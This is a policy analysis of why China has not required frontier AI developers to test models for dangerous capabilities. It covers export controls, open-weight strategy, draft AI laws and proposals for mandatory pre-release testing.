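According to Loke, when the 2023 rules on generative AI came out, the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to issue timely, narrow prohibitions and avoid deterring good-faith innovation. Analysts from the consultancy Trivium told the Sinica Podcast in July 2026 that the state was weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models against cybersecurity and controllability. They said that for 15 years China had hoped to build an alternative to American technology that would attract users abroad.

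Graylin reports that text chatbots bring in little revenue in China and that foreign demand has become the laboratories' main source of growth. A company could therefore lose foreign customers if a test delayed a release by several weeks. Graylin also says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, so the government would be delaying a company in which it has a stake.

But growth cannot be the whole explanation, because the government makes the same companies wait for clearance before they launch a chatbot. It evidently accepts delay when it considers a danger pressing, so the priority for growth probably matters most where officials think the danger is distant or hard to measure.

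### Small rules instead of one AI law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included submitting a draft AI Law to the legislature. Its 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI, according to AI Safety in China (2025). In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified law. One said conditions were "not ripe", and the other that a systematic law was "not advisable", on the grounds that such legislation would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

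Zhang Linghan, the law professor who helped draft the filing standard, denies that the government has given up on legislation. In essays from 2025, Zhang describes a sequence in which lawmakers add AI to existing laws (for example, by covering assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law), regulators issue small, targeted rules, and a comprehensive law comes later.

This explains why China has no general AI law, but a testing mandate does not need one. A rule requiring a dozen developers to test their strongest models for four dangers would be very narrow, and the CAC has already written a narrow rule for companion chatbots.

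### Safety as a compliance task

Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally follow the government's safety rules but already consider them burdensome, and that they do not treat safety as a research priority of their own. If so, few companies would ask for a mandate, and regulators would have few established company practices to turn into law.

In the months after the conference, some companies departed from this pattern. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skill, and DeepSeek published a release policy that no regulator had demanded. Even if Graylin is right about most laboratories, the finding is a better argument for a mandate than an explanation of why none exists, because a company that does what the rules require and little more will test for dangerous capabilities once a rule requires it.

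### Scarce computing power

Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power have less to spare for testing and are more likely to cut corners. Chinese laboratories do face a shortage. According to the Jamestown Foundation, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

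It is much less clear that the shortage prevents testing. At the price UK AISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a hundred long attacks on AISI's simulated company network would cost only about $119. Retraining a very large model to see how dangerous it can become would need far more computing power. A trial of whether a model helps amateurs in a laboratory mostly needs biologists, volunteers and time.

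The people who made this argument also had an interest in it, because they wanted better access to chips. Scarcity does not explain why the government has not required even the tests that need little computing power, though it may well explain why a laboratory runs few tests.

### What the state gains from open weights

A mandate that could stop an open release would also conflict with a policy that has served Beijing well. The Jamestown Foundation describes open weights as a response to China's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve Chinese models at their own expense. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to models with public weights, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

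Open weights have a security benefit too. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run the model offline and train it on classified data, and no supplier can withdraw access. Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Gu also worried that nobody can recall the weights after their release.

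Free models bring influence abroad. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Companies also have commercial motives for publishing weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that doing so made the company famous and brought in paying customers, and that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's API if it didn't publish weights.

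Moonshot technicians told a visitor in May that their research team favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted a closed model because it would bring in more revenue (The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*). A company with this kind of internal disagreement might welcome a safety rule that gave it a respectable reason to keep its best model closed.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told the Jamestown Foundation that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little for national security, because few people can run them at a threatening scale and the United States, which can, already has stronger models. This is the view of one employee of a company that publishes weights. Like Webster's point about the cost of hardware, it does little to address the risk from other well-funded attackers.

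### Graded management

Chinese officials and scholars often call the middle course between free release and a ban graded management (分级管理), which applies stricter rules to more sensitive technology. In May 2025, a government white paper on national security called for tiered management of AI and for systems of safety oversight and evaluation, but it did not specify the tiers.

Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, gave the most detailed version at the same court roundtable. Chen would have developers register basic open-source technology with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed.

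Huang Li, a scholar whose research has state funding, proposes a negative list. Under it, a developer could not publish a model's weights if someone could use them to find flaws in computer systems or to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

Both plans would need capability tests, whether or not this is stated. A regulator cannot put a model on Huang's list without finding out what it can do. The wording would also need a threshold, because almost any strong coding model can find some security flaws. Read literally, the wording would have barred the release of GLM-5.3's weights and probably those of many weaker models.

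By the summer, officials had shown some interest in these ideas. The Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and officials raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* lists options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China. Yet the laboratory leaders Graylin met that month reported no pressure to stop releasing their models' weights. Graylin suggested that the leaders might not have been told, that officials might disagree, or that the planned restriction might be narrower than press reports indicated.

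### The export controls of October 2026

The draft that followed supports the third explanation. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports. They proposed banning exports of 14 and restricting exports of the other 26. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, invited comments until 15 November.

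The controls concern the transfer of technology out of China, so a model's treatment depends largely on how it is transferred abroad. The table combines the Commerce Ministry spokesperson's explanation from the same day with examples from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

| What leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not controlled |
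| Use of a restricted model through an API, website or app | Not controlled |
| A new open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licence or similar, almost immediate |
| A restricted model installed on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A restricted model installed on other servers abroad | Licence needed |
| Technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code | Banned |
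| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data | Banned |
| Core technology of agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned |

The spokesperson said malicious actors outside government could use AI-generated malware against critical systems, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. They also said the different treatments reflected "graded and classified" management. The catalogue therefore grades AI partly by danger, but neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's explanation requires developers to test models for weapons knowledge, hacking skill or loss of control.

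The ministries set technical indicators for most of the technologies in the draft export controls. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that a model's ranking matters. A high rank is a reasonable sign that foreign rivals would want the technology, but it is a poor substitute for testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The draft would also ban exports of certain technologies for working with disease-causing microbes, but none of the spokesperson's AI examples concerns the information a model could give about those microbes.

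The plan's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the ministries adopt the final catalogue, a company must register before it exports a listed technology. On the form, the company mainly gives the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and value. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration had existed for only six days, which would have given the government very little time to test a model.

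The controls may still unintentionally encourage some testing. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and a general coding model can discover vulnerabilities, which is a restricted technology, and write malware, which is a banned one. A cautious company would want to know how well its model does each before publishing it. But there is no official method, so another company could decide that its model is an ordinary programming assistant without testing it.

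### Undecided, or moving towards tiers

In August 2026, two months before the draft, the Jamestown Foundation and Webster published different forecasts within four days of each other. The Jamestown Foundation argued that Beijing was moving toward a system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. It conceded that none of this was yet law.

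Webster thought Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. Xi had called for both in one speech in July, in keeping with an official doctrine that treats development and security as equally important. Webster expected officials to curb open releases only when they saw a security risk that outweighed the economic and reputational benefits and could not be reduced in other ways.

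Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will be the trigger, because identity checks and surveillance would make any AI-assisted campaign inside China easy to trace. A cyber disaster is a more likely trigger, especially if the world blamed a Chinese model and the recriminations resembled those over Covid. A laboratory demonstration that a model can help create a new pathogen might also alarm China's leaders. Even then, they might prefer to keep model weights open and make developers filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

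In the October draft, the ministries adopted grades, as the Jamestown Foundation had predicted, but they made the licence for open-source releases almost automatic and included no security review of frontier weights. In the title of its October brief, Concordia AI called the controls "not the end of open weight" (Concordia AI). Webster's description was still more accurate on testing, because the government had built a way to sort exports without deciding what level of danger should stop a release.

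### Three expert drafts of an AI law

Three groups of Chinese scholars have written a draft AI law. None of the drafts has official force.

| Institution | Lead drafter | Form | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Zhou Hui | Comprehensive law, about 30 pages | Experts' suggestion from independent research; neither the legislature nor the State Council asked for it |
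| China University of Political Science and Law | Zhang Linghan | Comprehensive law, about 30 pages | Scholars' suggestion |
| Nanjing University | Chen Kun | "Basic law" of principles, 13 pages, April 2026 | Experts' recommendation |

The Nanjing draft sorts AI by risk. Article 25 bans uses such as terrorism, harm to national security and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 lists high-risk activities, including those that affect life and safety or serve critical infrastructure. The article also covers systems that may cause systemic risk through capacities such as large-scale dissemination, "social mobilization" or cross-border diffusion.

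An open frontier model might well count as high-risk under the last heading, because people in every country can download it. But that heading concerns how far a system's effects can spread, which a developer could establish without asking the model any questions about weapons. The ban on terrorist uses would apply to the terrorist and would not require the developer to find out beforehand how much help the model could give.

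AI Safety in China compares the three drafts and describes no capability test in any of them, no class of models that would have to take one, and no penalty for skipping it. The comparison focuses on their structure, so the two longer drafts may contain duties that it leaves out. The omission looks deliberate in the Nanjing draft, because Chen Kun wants a short basic law to set principles and separate laws to regulate risk, promote innovation and govern the state's own use of AI. A testing duty would belong in the risk law.

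Zhang Linghan and a colleague, He Jiaxin, have also proposed exempting some open models from duties such as algorithm registration. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a risk assessment and a model card, install safeguards and fix flaws that users report. This would encourage some testing, but trying to make money from a model might disqualify it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all sell access to their models, so the incentive might not apply to the developers that matter most.

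### Testing as emergency preparation

In a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, James Zhang, Zongze Wu and colleagues suggest that China require its frontier developers to adopt safety policies like those American companies publish. China could do this without waiting for an AI law, and they argue that the policies would put into practice what Chinese leaders already say they want.

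The argument for mandatory tests starts from Chinese emergency management, which covers preventing and detecting emergencies as well as responding to them. In 2025 Xi called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. That year's national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. TC260's guidance mentioned AI help with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that copy themselves.

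Under the proposal, each frontier developer would publish a policy that names the dangerous capabilities it will look for, and would test every new frontier model for them before deployment. If a model had one of these capabilities, the developer would take precautions it had chosen in advance. A dangerous test result would therefore serve as an early warning. Chinese regulators already enforce detailed rules on content, so according to the proposal, they have the tools to enforce these requirements as well.

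The plan's main attraction is that it would make testing part of a system Chinese officials know and have promised to extend to AI. It would also apply emergency planning to dangers found before launch, which TC260's emergency guidelines do not clearly cover.

As with any extension of the filing test, the power to require catastrophic-risk tests doesn't mean regulators can judge the results, which would take new expertise. The emergency plan is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Officials who group AI incidents with earthquakes may be thinking of a power grid or payment system failure, and a biology test isn't needed for either.

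When the paper appeared, no leading Chinese company had published such a policy. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy now gives regulators a domestic example to copy, but they would need to add a fixed capability level because DeepSeek's tiers shift with its competitors' capabilities.

### The case against a mandate, and the replies

The most serious objection is that the tests are immature, so a law could lock in a bad method for years. State-media critics of a unified AI law similarly complained that it would be too rigid. But a mandate could require developers to test for named dangers, publish their methods and explain why they released the model, without prescribing how to test. TC260 could then update the technical guidance every year, as it already does with its framework. Imperfect tests can also detect large changes. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on ExploitBench,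 an increase too large to be explained by reasonable disagreements about scoring.

Mandatory tests could also entrench large firms, because a start-up would find it harder than Alibaba to pay for biologists and security experts. That might be particularly unwelcome in China, where several of the best open models come from start-ups. The field is already shrinking. Graylin recalls more than 100 models on display at the 2025 conference and says the number has since fallen dramatically.

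A capability threshold would exempt most small companies from mandatory tests, since few of them train frontier models. Shared testing tools would lower the cost for the rest. Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass platform already runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and closed models. But Triolo points out that the laboratory develops its own frontier models and has commercial operations, so a start-up might hesitate to give it an unreleased model that competes with the laboratory's own. A public testing centre would need to be independent of developers and have a legal right to early access to their models.

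The last objection is that foreign rivals face no equal duty, so China would slow its own companies while American ones moved ahead. This objection is less persuasive than it was a few years ago, because California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules based on published safety policies, and the American government has in practice restricted some releases. American companies still have an advantage, because most of them sell access to closed models, whereas a Chinese developer of open models might have to withhold the weights.

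That burden comes mainly from the red line rather than the test. China could require developers to measure dangerous capabilities and report the results confidentially before it decides which ones should block a release. Most companies would lose a few weeks at worst, and the government would learn whether the models it allows onto the internet are as harmless as it assumes in its policy.
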